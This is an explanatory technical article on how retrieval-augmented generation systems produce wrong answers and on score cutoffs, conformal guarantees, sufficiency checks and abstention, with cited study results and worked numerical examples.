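# Score cutoffs, abstention and disclaimers against wrong answers in retrieval-augmented generation

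## How retrieval-augmented systems come to give wrong answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. A search program fetches passages relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A company can use it to ask questions about its own contracts, medical records or manuals, which were not in the model's training data, and can change the answers by changing the documents. Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of changing the documents on questions about 82 political offices whose holders changed between 2016 and 2018. Their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders when it used a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 12% of them when it used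 a 2018 copy.

Retrieval prevents most mistakes when the documents fit the questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products on 1,000 short factual questions, with a collection containing one web document gathered for each question. The products answered 2–3% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 56% for a model working without documents. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. Errors are much more common with harder material and a weaker model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) counted 27% of responses as incorrect on about 3,100 questions about finance, law and medicine. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false or that the available evidence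 does not support.

### One question through the pipeline

One question in Leung and colleagues' test is how much a company called Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents do not give the figure. The system answered that Green Fields raised no funds that month, but the documents do not support that either.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, or chunks. Leung and colleagues used passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), each overlapping the next by 25. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. In an example from Microsoft's documentation for its Azure search service, the vector for a query about hotels is close to the vectors for documents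 about hotels.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The search program compares this vector q with each passage vector d, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program ranks the passages by score and returns the k highest, the "top k". Leung and colleagues set k to 8. A second model, the reranker, then compared the eight passages with the question again and kept the best five.

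Finally, the language model receives the five passages, the question and an instruction, and generates an answer. In this system, the instruction was to say "I don't know" when the model did not know, and not to make anything up. The passages for the Green Fields question covered events of 2018 and did not mention fundraising, but the model responded with a denial instead of "I don't know".

Top-k search never returns an empty result, so the model gets no hint that anything is missing. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* explains that the engine returns the k nearest passages even for a nonsensical query, whereas a keyword search for a term absent from the collection returns nothing. In its sample query for Azure services that support full text search, the right product comes first with a score of 0.800, followed by a monitoring product at 0.789 and a media product at 0.787.

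A passage can also be on topic without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory contained the Room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped or deleted web addresses is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

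The model, meanwhile, has a second source to draw on: the knowledge stored in its weights during training. Lewis and colleagues' system got 11.8% of questions right on one benchmark even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the competition between the two sources with a simple formula. The model's output is the answer y with the highest value of

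λ · s_param(y) + (1 − λ) · s_ctx(y)

where s_param is the support for y from the weights, s_ctx is the support from the retrieved passages, and λ is a number that varies with the question. For well-known facts λ is high and the weights dominate. Where the model's internal confidence is low, λ falls and the passages decide. The formula is an abstraction of measured behaviour, and no such line exists in the program, but it helps to explain why the same system can ignore a passage on one question and repeat a false one on the next.

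### The answer is not in the collection

Green Fields is a case of this kind, as are 18 questions in Do Rosario and colleagues' test for which the collected web page turned out to lack the answer. They asked each product these questions three times, for 54 trials per product. The product built on Google's Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. Google's and OpenAI's products had received the same explicit instruction to decline when the documents gave no support, so the instruction alone does not explain the gap between them. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to sample size.

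Of the Gemini product's 53 answers, 33 were correct, because the questions concerned public facts that the model had often learned in training. An ordinary accuracy score therefore rewards answering. The model would not have learned the contents of a firm's private records, and Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behavior to produce fabrications there, but they did not test this.

### The answer is there, but the search misses it

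A system can lose an answer when it splits documents into passages, before any search takes place. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut documents into 80-token passages and discarded very short leftovers, a common cleaning step. This removed or broke up the answers to 23 of 500 questions. With 140-token passages, only 3 questions were affected.

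Splitting a document into passages can also keep a search from finding an answer, even when the answer stays in one piece. Leung and colleagues asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. One passage gave the reason, that 60% of the world's typhoons form in the ocean the Philippines faces, but it referred to the Philippines only as "the country". The name was in the previous passage, so the search ranked the useful passage too low.

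Embeddings have limits of their own. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents with vectors of d dimensions. They ask what it takes for every possible set of k documents to be the top k for some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. The queries for any two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and a d-dimensional sphere has room for only so many points at that spacing. The number of sets therefore cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d, which gives

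d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. For a million documents, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 52 dimensions. The embedding models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096, so the theorem by itself is no obstacle to a system that fetches ten passages. It starts to bind at k = 1,000, where the minimum is 3,296.

Actual embedding models fall well short of what the geometry allows. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each of which had two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, came close to a perfect score. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms in a smaller version of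 the test, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%. Many systems run both keyword search and embedding search because they miss different documents.

A reranker can cause a wrong answer by dropping a relevant passage that the search found. Leung and colleagues' system was asked which of two defendants received the longer sentence, and it named the one sentenced to four years. The search had returned the passage giving the other defendant's sentence as eight years, but the reranker had dropped it.

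### The passage is there, but the model misreads it

*GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test built on intelligence reports, gives the model the correct passages, which separates errors in answering from errors in search. The best model on its leaderboard, Llama-3.3-70B, still gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 47% of questions that call for inference and 70% of questions about risk. "Flawed" means anything below the top mark on a three-point scale, so it includes incomplete answers as well as false ones. Search was a small problem by comparison, since BM25's top ten results included at least one passage cited in the reference answer for 93–96% of questions.

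Fetching more passages makes it likelier that the right one is among them, but also makes it harder for the model to pick out. When Muthyam went from two passages to five, the search found the right source for 83% of questions, up from 73%, but the share of exactly matching answers fell from 46% to 37%. The model was small and old, and five passages nearly filled its input window, so the drop is probably steeper than a current model would show.

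Leung and colleagues tried to identify the stage at which each of 832 wrong responses went wrong. An automatic classifier traced 239 to splitting, 262 to search, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. By its count, about two thirds of the errors arose before generation. The classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage only 58% of the time, which is poor, but the annotators placed an even larger share before generation, three quarters of the errors in their sample. Wrong responses to questions that the documents don't answer mostly count as generation errors in this scheme, because the model should have declined to answer.

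Readers of the finished answer can't easily tell these failures apart. Do Rosario and colleagues looked at wrong answers to questions the collection covered, in the two products that reveal whether the search returned anything. Sources accompanied 98% of the wrong answers in one product and all of them in the other.

### The passage itself is false

Leung and colleagues did not count faults in the documents. The earlier *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists missing content, low ranking, passages lost before they reach the model, and answers the model fails to extract, but it also omits faults in the documents. Yet Lewis and colleagues had conceded in 2020 that no external source is likely to be entirely factual.

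Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a passage claiming that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that repeats the claim is faithful to its evidence but wrong. They altered names, dates and other details in the passages for 2,250 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models answered between 76% and 79% correctly. The comparison is not quite fair, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the alterations. When they inserted common misconceptions as evidence, as a deliberate worst case, accuracy fell to 15.0%.

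Telling Gemini to override the passage when it conflicted with established facts raised the figure from 63.0% to 73.5%. This works only if the model learned the relevant fact in training, which it may not have done if the passage comes from an outdated price list or a hospital's own protocol with a wrong dosage.

### Counting answers and abstentions

Suppose a collection holds the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. A system with no gate, meaning no rule for declining to answer, answers all 100 and gets 68 right and 32 wrong. For simplicity, assume it gets all 20 unanswerable questions wrong. The other 12 errors are then on answerable questions, where the system missed the right passage, misread it, or relied on a false one.

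Abstention is declining to answer for lack of evidence or knowledge. Rashtchian and Juan measure systems that abstain by coverage, the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that it answers correctly. False abstention is declining a question that the system would have answered correctly. The table compares the system without a gate, with a gate that declines exactly the 20 unanswerable questions, and with an imperfect gate. The imperfect gate declines 15 of the 20 unanswerable questions, 2 of the 12 answerable questions that the system would have answered wrongly, and 8 answerable questions that it would have answered correctly.

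| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective accuracy | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| Gate that declines exactly the 20 | 68 | 12 | 20 | 80% | 85% | 0 |
| Imperfect gate | 60 | 15 | 25 | 75% | 80% | 8 |

Even the gate with perfect information about what the collection contains lets through 12 wrong answers. Real systems also use their weights to correctly answer some questions that can't be answered from the collection, as the Gemini product did. Declining to answer such a question is a false abstention by the definition above, but Do Rosario and colleagues penalise a system for answering it, because they think a document assistant should not answer without documents. Which rule is better depends on whether users want a correct answer or a traceable one.

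### Three responses

Designers who accept that some wrong answers will get through have three main ways to respond. They can set a score cutoff, a minimum retrieval score below which the system drops a passage or declines to answer. They can have a judge or the answering model check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, which is called sufficient context. Or they can answer everything and attach a disclaimer, a general warning that the system can err, which leaves all 32 wrong answers in place and relies on the reader to catch them.

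The case for score cutoffs, abstention and disclaimers depends on four factual questions: whether retrieval scores predict that the passages contain the answer, whether models abstain at the right times, what people who wanted an answer lose when a model abstains, and whether warnings change what people do with a wrong answer.

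## The case for blocking answers when retrieval scores are low

A top-k search always gives the language model passages to answer from, but a score cutoff lets the search return nothing. If no passage scores high enough, the program replies with a fixed message such as "not found in these documents" and never calls the model.

### The gate, step by step

The usual score is the cosine similarity, cos(q, d), between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d: their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Two-number vectors are enough to show the arithmetic. Let q be (3, 4) and let three passages be (4, 3), (5, 0) and (4, −3). Every vector here has length 5, so the first passage scores (3·4 + 4·3) / 25 = 0.96. The second scores 15/25 = 0.60 and the third scores 0. With a cutoff τ, the gate runs as follows:

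1. Turn the question into a vector q.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between q and the passages, and take the k highest.
3. Drop every passage that scores below τ.
4. If no passage remains, return the fixed message and stop.
5. Otherwise, send the question and the remaining passages to the model.

In the example, a cutoff of τ = 0.75 keeps only the first passage. A cutoff of τ = 0.97 keeps none, so the user gets the fixed message. Step 4 depends only on the best score, because if that score fails, the others do too. The lower scores only affect how much text the model receives.

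*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, filter passages with fixed similarity cutoffs. Google Cloud's *Filter searches by document-level relevance* describes a similar setting between 0 and 1, with 0.871 in its sample request. That setting covers only step 3. IBM's *Creating knowledge bases* describes a full gate. The developer sets the minimum confidence that the retrieved documents answer the question, using five levels from "Off" to "Highest". Below the chosen level, the system returns an "I don't know" message without generating an answer. The default level is "Low", but IBM's software ignores the setting in its default "dynamic" mode, so a developer who wants the gate must also change the mode.

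### Why supporters favour it

The gate adds very little computation, because the search has already produced the scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024) timed one of the more elaborate versions, a weighted sum of ten scores, in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*. With a small embedding model on an ordinary laptop chip, it added 1.2% to the time needed to compute the scores. The gate also works with search services that return only scores. Whenever it blocks an answer, the system skips the call to the language model, which is usually the slowest and most expensive step.

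Decisions based on a score cutoff are also easy to check. A log entry can record that the best score was 0.58 and the cutoff 0.60, and anyone with the same index and embedding model can recompute the score. An operator considering a different cutoff can use old logs to list the questions on which the decision would change. An "I don't know" generated by a model comes with no comparable number to inspect, and rewording the question may change the response.

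Perhaps the best argument for the gate is that it runs before the model, so its decisions don't depend on whether the model follows an instruction to decline unsupported questions. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, Google's and OpenAI's products had the same instruction, but OpenAI's usually declined such questions and Google's almost never did. If a designer relies on the instruction alone, a model upgrade may change how often the system declines.

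This argument is most convincing for questions far from the collection's subject, such as a geography question asked of a staff handbook. It is weaker for a case like Green Fields, where the passages covered the right period but not the fundraising, and may well have scored high. Mohammadian and Nemati tested a working gate in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG* and concluded that similarity alone does not establish that a question is answerable. A supporter can accept that and still want the gate as a first filter, since it leaves fewer questions for a slower check.

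### Which score to compare with the cutoff

Anyone who sets a cutoff on the best score assumes that a score of 0.85 means the same thing for every question. Holdcroft and colleagues dispute this with two questions that both have a best score of 0.85, although only one search succeeded. In the successful search, the relevant passage scores well above the rest, while in the failed one, many passages are about equally close to the topic. The table applies several signals to two sets of five scores, invented here to show the contrast. The scores run from s₁, the highest, to s₅, and σ is their standard deviation.

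| Signal | One passage stands out: 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | Scores nearly level: 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, s₁ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gap to the second, s₁ − s₂ | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Gap to the last, s₁ − s₅ | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Spread, σ | 0.102 | 0.007 |
| Best score times spread, s₁ × σ | 0.087 | 0.006 |

No cutoff on the best score can separate these two questions, but a cutoff of 0.10 on either gap can. Holdcroft and colleagues found that the gap to the last passage predicted a successful search better than the best score did for nearly every embedding model they tested. But a gap can be small even when the search succeeds. In Microsoft's sample query, the right product came first but led the third result by only 0.013. If several passages in a collection each contain the answer, they may all score high and leave no gap between first and second.

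Instead of choosing one signal, a designer can fit a formula to all the scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use

u = β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + βₖsₖ

and learn the weights β from questions for which people have marked the relevant passages. The value of u estimates how well the system has ranked the passages, and the system abstains when u is at or below the cutoff. On average the formula needed 38 marked questions to outperform the simple spread, with a range from 9 to 80 across six datasets. The price is that weights learned on one kind of question often did worse than the spread on another kind.

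The score can also come from a reranker. Unlike an embedding model, a typical reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it is more likely to detect that a passage names the right company but the wrong year. The system has to run the reranker on every candidate passage for each new question, which takes longer than comparing stored vectors.

Reranker scores have their own scales. Cohere's *Reranking best practices* warns against reading a score of 0.91 as twice the relevance of a score of 0.04. The scale can also change when a reranker is updated. Pinecone's *Rerank results* says that scores from Cohere's Rerank 4 Fast are not comparable with those from version 3.5, and that any fixed cutoff needs to be recalibrated. Pajaziti (2026), in *Building a Reliable Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) System with Hallucination Awareness*, used gaps between reranker scores to decide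 how many passages to send to the model, a milder step than blocking answers. The system still refused some questions unnecessarily.

### Choosing a cutoff on held-out questions

Because score scales differ, a cutoff copied from another system is of little use. Cohere suggests calibrating with 30 to 50 typical questions, pairing each with a document that is only just relevant, and using the average score as a reference point. This gives a rough boundary between relevant and irrelevant documents, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the cutoff would prevent or how many correct ones it would block.

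The designer needs held-out questions for that, meaning questions not used to build the system, and some must be unanswerable from the collection. With only answerable questions, the designer can see the right answers that a higher cutoff loses, but not how many unanswerable questions it stops. The choice of unanswerable questions also matters. Mohammadian and Nemati tested a gate on the text of the Harry Potter novels with 100 questions about the books, 50 general-knowledge questions and 25 "adjacent" questions about topics such as the films and their actors. Without the adjacent questions, all the unanswerable questions would have been on unrelated subjects. Before tuning, their system had a cutoff of 0.85 on the eight best passages. As they adjusted it to accept more questions about the books, it also blocked fewer of the unrelated ones.

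To choose a cutoff, the designer runs the system once without a gate and records each question's best retrieval score and whether the answer was right. The designer can then evaluate any cutoff by counting the right and wrong answers to questions that score above it, without running the system again. But if the gate also removes low-scoring passages from questions it lets through, the prompts change and the answers may too, so the designer should rerun the system at the cutoffs being seriously considered.

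*DeclineCraft* (2026) describes a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage as the cutoff varies. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports results with the typical shape: raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.30 with Llama-3.1-8B reduced coverage from 84.0% to 74.3% and the error rate among answered questions from 27.1% to 21.0%. The score came from a trained component rather than the search, but a designer would read a curve for retrieval scores in the same way.

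The 100 questions from the previous section, 80 of which are answerable, can serve as an example of such a count. Suppose the system records the best retrieval score for each question and the answers it lets through stay the same.

| Cutoff | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective accuracy | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
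| 0.75 | 44 | 7 | 49 | 51% | 86% | 24 |

Introducing the cutoff at 0.60 blocks 13 wrong answers and 5 right ones. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.75 blocks another 12 wrong answers but also another 19 right ones, nearly four times as many as the first step. We would expect this if low scores go mostly with bad answers and middling scores go with a mixture of good and bad ones.

Selective accuracy does not show the difference, because it rises by 9 points at each step. At a cutoff of 0.75, it exceeds the 85% reached by the gate that declined exactly the 20 unanswerable questions, although that gate lost no right answers and the 0.75 cutoff loses 24. Whether the second step is worth taking depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

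A cutoff chosen this way declines fairly close to the intended share of new questions of the same kind. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues set cutoffs meant to decline 10%, 50% or 90% of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. On questions held back for testing, the actual rates differed from the targets by less than 2 percentage points on average.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

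Some methods attach a guarantee to the cutoff. Most of them use conformal prediction, which sets a cutoff from labelled examples so that a chosen kind of error stays below a chosen rate α. In *CONFLARE*, Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues (2024) apply it to cosine similarity. They collect questions that the documents can answer and record the score of the highest-ranked passage that contains each answer. They then set the cutoff low enough that all but a share α of those passages would pass.

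Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, give the exact rule for a closely related filter. They convert each similarity to a distance, A = 1 − cos(q, d), and sort the n distances from the calibration examples. The cutoff is the distance in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Applied to 99 calibration questions with α = 10%, the rule picks the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 0.42, the system keeps passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.58. The reasoning is short. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the distance of its answer passage is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 with a probability of at least 90%.

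This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new ones are alike enough that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Random draws from one stream of user questions satisfy the assumption. It may fail if a language model wrote the calibration questions or if users' interests change after calibration.

A conformal cutoff is one fixed number, like a cutoff set by hand, but the designer knows how much relevant material it keeps. On a collection of multilingual news, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a cosine cutoff of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant passages on average, while 0.60 kept only 43%. Their conformal cutoffs met every target for the share of relevant passages kept, from 60% to 95%. With a 95% target, the embedding-based filter removed 22% of the retrieved text, and a measure of the answers' factual quality rose from 0.69 to 0.72.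 A language model decided which passages counted as relevant, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels.

This guarantee limits over-blocking. In the example with 99 questions, the gate would wrongly block at most 10% of answerable questions on average. It doesn't cover unanswerable questions, because Rouzrokh and colleagues calibrate only on answerable ones. A stricter guarantee lowers the cutoff, which can let more unanswerable questions through. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model reads the passage correctly.

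*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) extends the idea to conflicting evidence. In one example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph supports it by giving 40,625 cases, and another contradicts it by giving 40,627. A model scores each passage on whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and separate cutoffs produce one set of supporting passages and one of contradicting passages. Each set includes at least one valid passage with probability 1 − α, provided that the search found one. Jenkins and Cardei state that this does not guarantee factual correctness. When they applied cutoffs calibrated on one dataset to another, the share of claims with a valid passage fell short of the target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

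Other guarantees concern the answers. *TRAQ* (2023) produces a set of candidate answers that includes the correct one with a chosen probability, which is of limited use to someone who wants a single answer. *C-RAG* (2024) bounds the risk of errors in generated text and extends the bound to cover some changes in the questions.

Jia, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceRAG*, bound the quantity most relevant to a gate, the error rate among answered questions. Their system first tries to answer without retrieval, turns to retrieval if the model is uncertain, and abstains if it is still uncertain. For each pair of cutoffs, they count the M calibration questions that the system answers and the K that it gets wrong. They then calculate

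p = P(Bin(M, α) ≤ K)

This is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were α. A pair is certified if p is small enough after a correction for testing many pairs, and the system uses the certified pair that lets it answer the most questions. If the calibration questions are independent draws from the same source as future ones, the true error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the designer chooses. In repeated tests with δ = 10%, the measured error rate exceeded α in fewer than 10% of trials.

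That system gets its uncertainty scores from the model, by default by measuring how much the meaning varies between several answers to the same question. The gate is therefore no longer fast or independent of the model. The binomial test, however, works with any score, including cosine similarity. At the cutoff of 0.75 in the toy set, 7 of 51 answers are wrong, or 14%. For α = 20%, p is 0.17, too high to certify at δ = 10%. For α = 25%, p is 0.04, which is low enough if the designer fixed the cutoff in advance. A hundred labelled questions can thus let the designer promise an error rate of at most 25%, well above the 14% observed.

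Strict targets for factual support can leave most responses empty. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a filter that removes weakly supported claims from answers after the model has written them. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence fully supported 62% of unfiltered responses. A 90% target raised this to 90%, but only 61% of responses still had any text. With a 95% target, 21% did. These figures are rough because the test used only 60 questions, repeatedly split in half for calibration and testing.

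A cutoff on a single score may also be unable to guarantee the promised error rate. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model answers only if two scores pass their cutoffs, one for whether the question is answerable and one for confidence in the answer. The answerability cutoff alone could not certify an error rate below 31% on answerable questions for any model tested, because right and wrong answers had similar answerability scores. A retrieval score measures something closer to answerability than to correctness, so a cutoff on it probably has the same weakness.

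There is also a minimum number of abstentions that no choice of score can avoid. If a system gets a share μ of all questions wrong and its designer wants at most a share α of the answered ones to be wrong, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that it must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions, when each answer counts as simply right or wrong. In the toy set μ is 32%, so reaching a 10% error rate means declining at least 24% of questions. Reaching the 14% error rate of the 0.75 cutoff requires declining only about 21 of the 100, whereas that cutoff declined 49. The other 28 abstentions are the price of a score that ranks some right answers below wrong ones. If a score carries no information about errors, the paper proves, the only rule that can guarantee a rate below μ is to decline every question.

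## The case for judging whether the evidence suffices

A score cutoff can let through passages that are on topic but lack the answer, like those in the Green Fields case. Supporters of a sufficiency check want to test directly whether the passages, taken together, answer the question. A separate judge model can decide this, or the answering model can decide it while writing its reply.

### What counts as sufficient

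*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, gives the standard definition. Retrieved text is sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. An answer is plausible if it could answer the question, as a place could answer a question about someone's birthplace. The text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialised knowledge that the text does not supply.

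If the question is which country Ali lives in, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The answer can also depend on several facts. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text gives the publisher as the British Railways Board and the board's dates as 1963 to 2001. If these facts were in separate passages, the one with the dates might score low on similarity, since it need not mention the booklet. A cutoff could then drop it, but a sufficiency check covers both passages together.

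The definition does not refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions, which have no answer key. However, false text can also be sufficient, so even a perfect sufficiency check would let through the passage about knuckle-cracking and arthritis.

### How accurately a model can judge sufficiency

Joren and colleagues' best automatic rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt containing one worked example. The prompt has the model list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, answer them, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the same research, shows the rater judging whether a retrieved text is sufficient to answer how many Nobel Peace Prize laureates have been assassinated. The text, about 500,000 characters long, lists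 the laureates with information about each. The rater found three who had been assassinated and labelled the text sufficient, because a reader could count them.

The researchers compared the rater with human labels on 115 pairs of questions and texts. They deliberately made the set hard, for example by adding closely related text that did not answer the question. The rater agreed with the human label on 93% of the pairs, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, agreement fell to 87%. FLAMe, a smaller rating model that costs less to run, reached 88%. Checking whether the known correct answer appears in the text reached 81%, but a live system couldn't use this method because it wouldn't have the correct answer.

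### What models do when the evidence falls short

Joren and colleagues then gave the same 115 questions to five models and sorted the responses by the human labels. They count every incorrect answer as a hallucination. The table gives separate percentages for the 63 questions with sufficient context and the 52 without, so one question changes a percentage by almost two points.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
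|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the pattern most clearly, with wrong answers on 3% of questions when the text sufficed and 37% when it did not. All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text but still answered 15–40% of those questions wrongly.

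The versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o in the study date from May to August 2024, and current models may behave differently. The main prompts also called for an answer based only on the search results and did not include "I don't know" as an option. Some of the wrong answers may therefore result more from the instruction than from an inability to detect missing evidence.

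Retrieval seems to make models less willing to abstain. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which it answers at least half of the questions in every dataset correctly, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. In a post about the research, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and 66.1% with insufficient text. These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second only those for which the retrieved text was insufficient, which may be harder.

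### Right answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues advise against a gate that declines whenever the judge labels the passages insufficient, because models often answer such questions correctly. They used their automatic rater to label three larger sets of questions: FreshQA (facts that change over time), MuSiQue (questions that combine two to four facts) and HotpotQA (questions based on Wikipedia). The rater labeled the text insufficient for 23% of the FreshQA questions and 55% of the MuSiQue questions. The leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text.

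Some of these successes are luck, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. In other cases the text contains part of the answer and the model learned the rest in training. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model must have learned in training. Joren and colleagues think answers the models had already learned explain most of the successes, although models also correctly answered some questions that they had failed without retrieval. Other successes are due to the rater's mistakes.

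The paper's percentages allow a rough estimate of the effect of a strict gate, one that declines to answer whenever the rater finds the text insufficient. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o was right on 83.4% of questions with sufficient text and 61.4% of the others. Without a gate, it would answer about 71 of every 100 questions correctly. With the gate, it would answer only 45, and 37 of those answers would be right. Selective accuracy would rise from 71% to 83%, but the system would lose 34 correct answers.

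The balance also depends on how well the model abstains on its own. On the 52 human-labelled questions with insufficient text, a strict gate would have blocked 21 wrong answers and 5 right ones from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones from GPT-4o. A designer who wants only traceable answers may accept losing the right ones.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues' alternative, selective generation, treats the sufficiency label as one of two pieces of evidence about whether an answer is right. The other is the answering model's confidence. The method runs as follows:

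1. The answering model produces an answer from the question and the retrieved text.
2. The system obtains a confidence c between 0 and 1. For open models, it samples 20 answers and asks the model repeatedly whether the answer is correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, it asks once for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and keeps the likelier one.
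3. FLAMe labels the retrieved text, giving s = 1 for sufficient and s = 0 for insufficient.
4. A logistic regression combines c and s into an estimated probability p that the answer is right.
5. The system gives the answer if p reaches a chosen cutoff, and abstains otherwise.

The regression in step 4 has the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s)))

where the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ come from questions with known answers. (Joren and colleagues predict wrong answers instead of right ones, which only reverses the signs.) Suppose the weights are −2, 3 and 1 and the cutoff is 0.65. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets p = 0.80 if the text is sufficient and p = 0.60 if it is not, so the system gives it in the first case and abstains in the second. With a confidence of 0.95, an answer passes even when the text is insufficient, since p is 0.70. A strict gate would have blocked it.

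The researchers report that, across Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, the method raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% compared with a cutoff on confidence alone. That gain comes from adding the sufficiency label, not from abstaining. It was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA, at over 10% when the system answered only the questions it was predicted most likely to get right. Gemini gained over 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, and confidence alone identified most of the errors that the method could predict.

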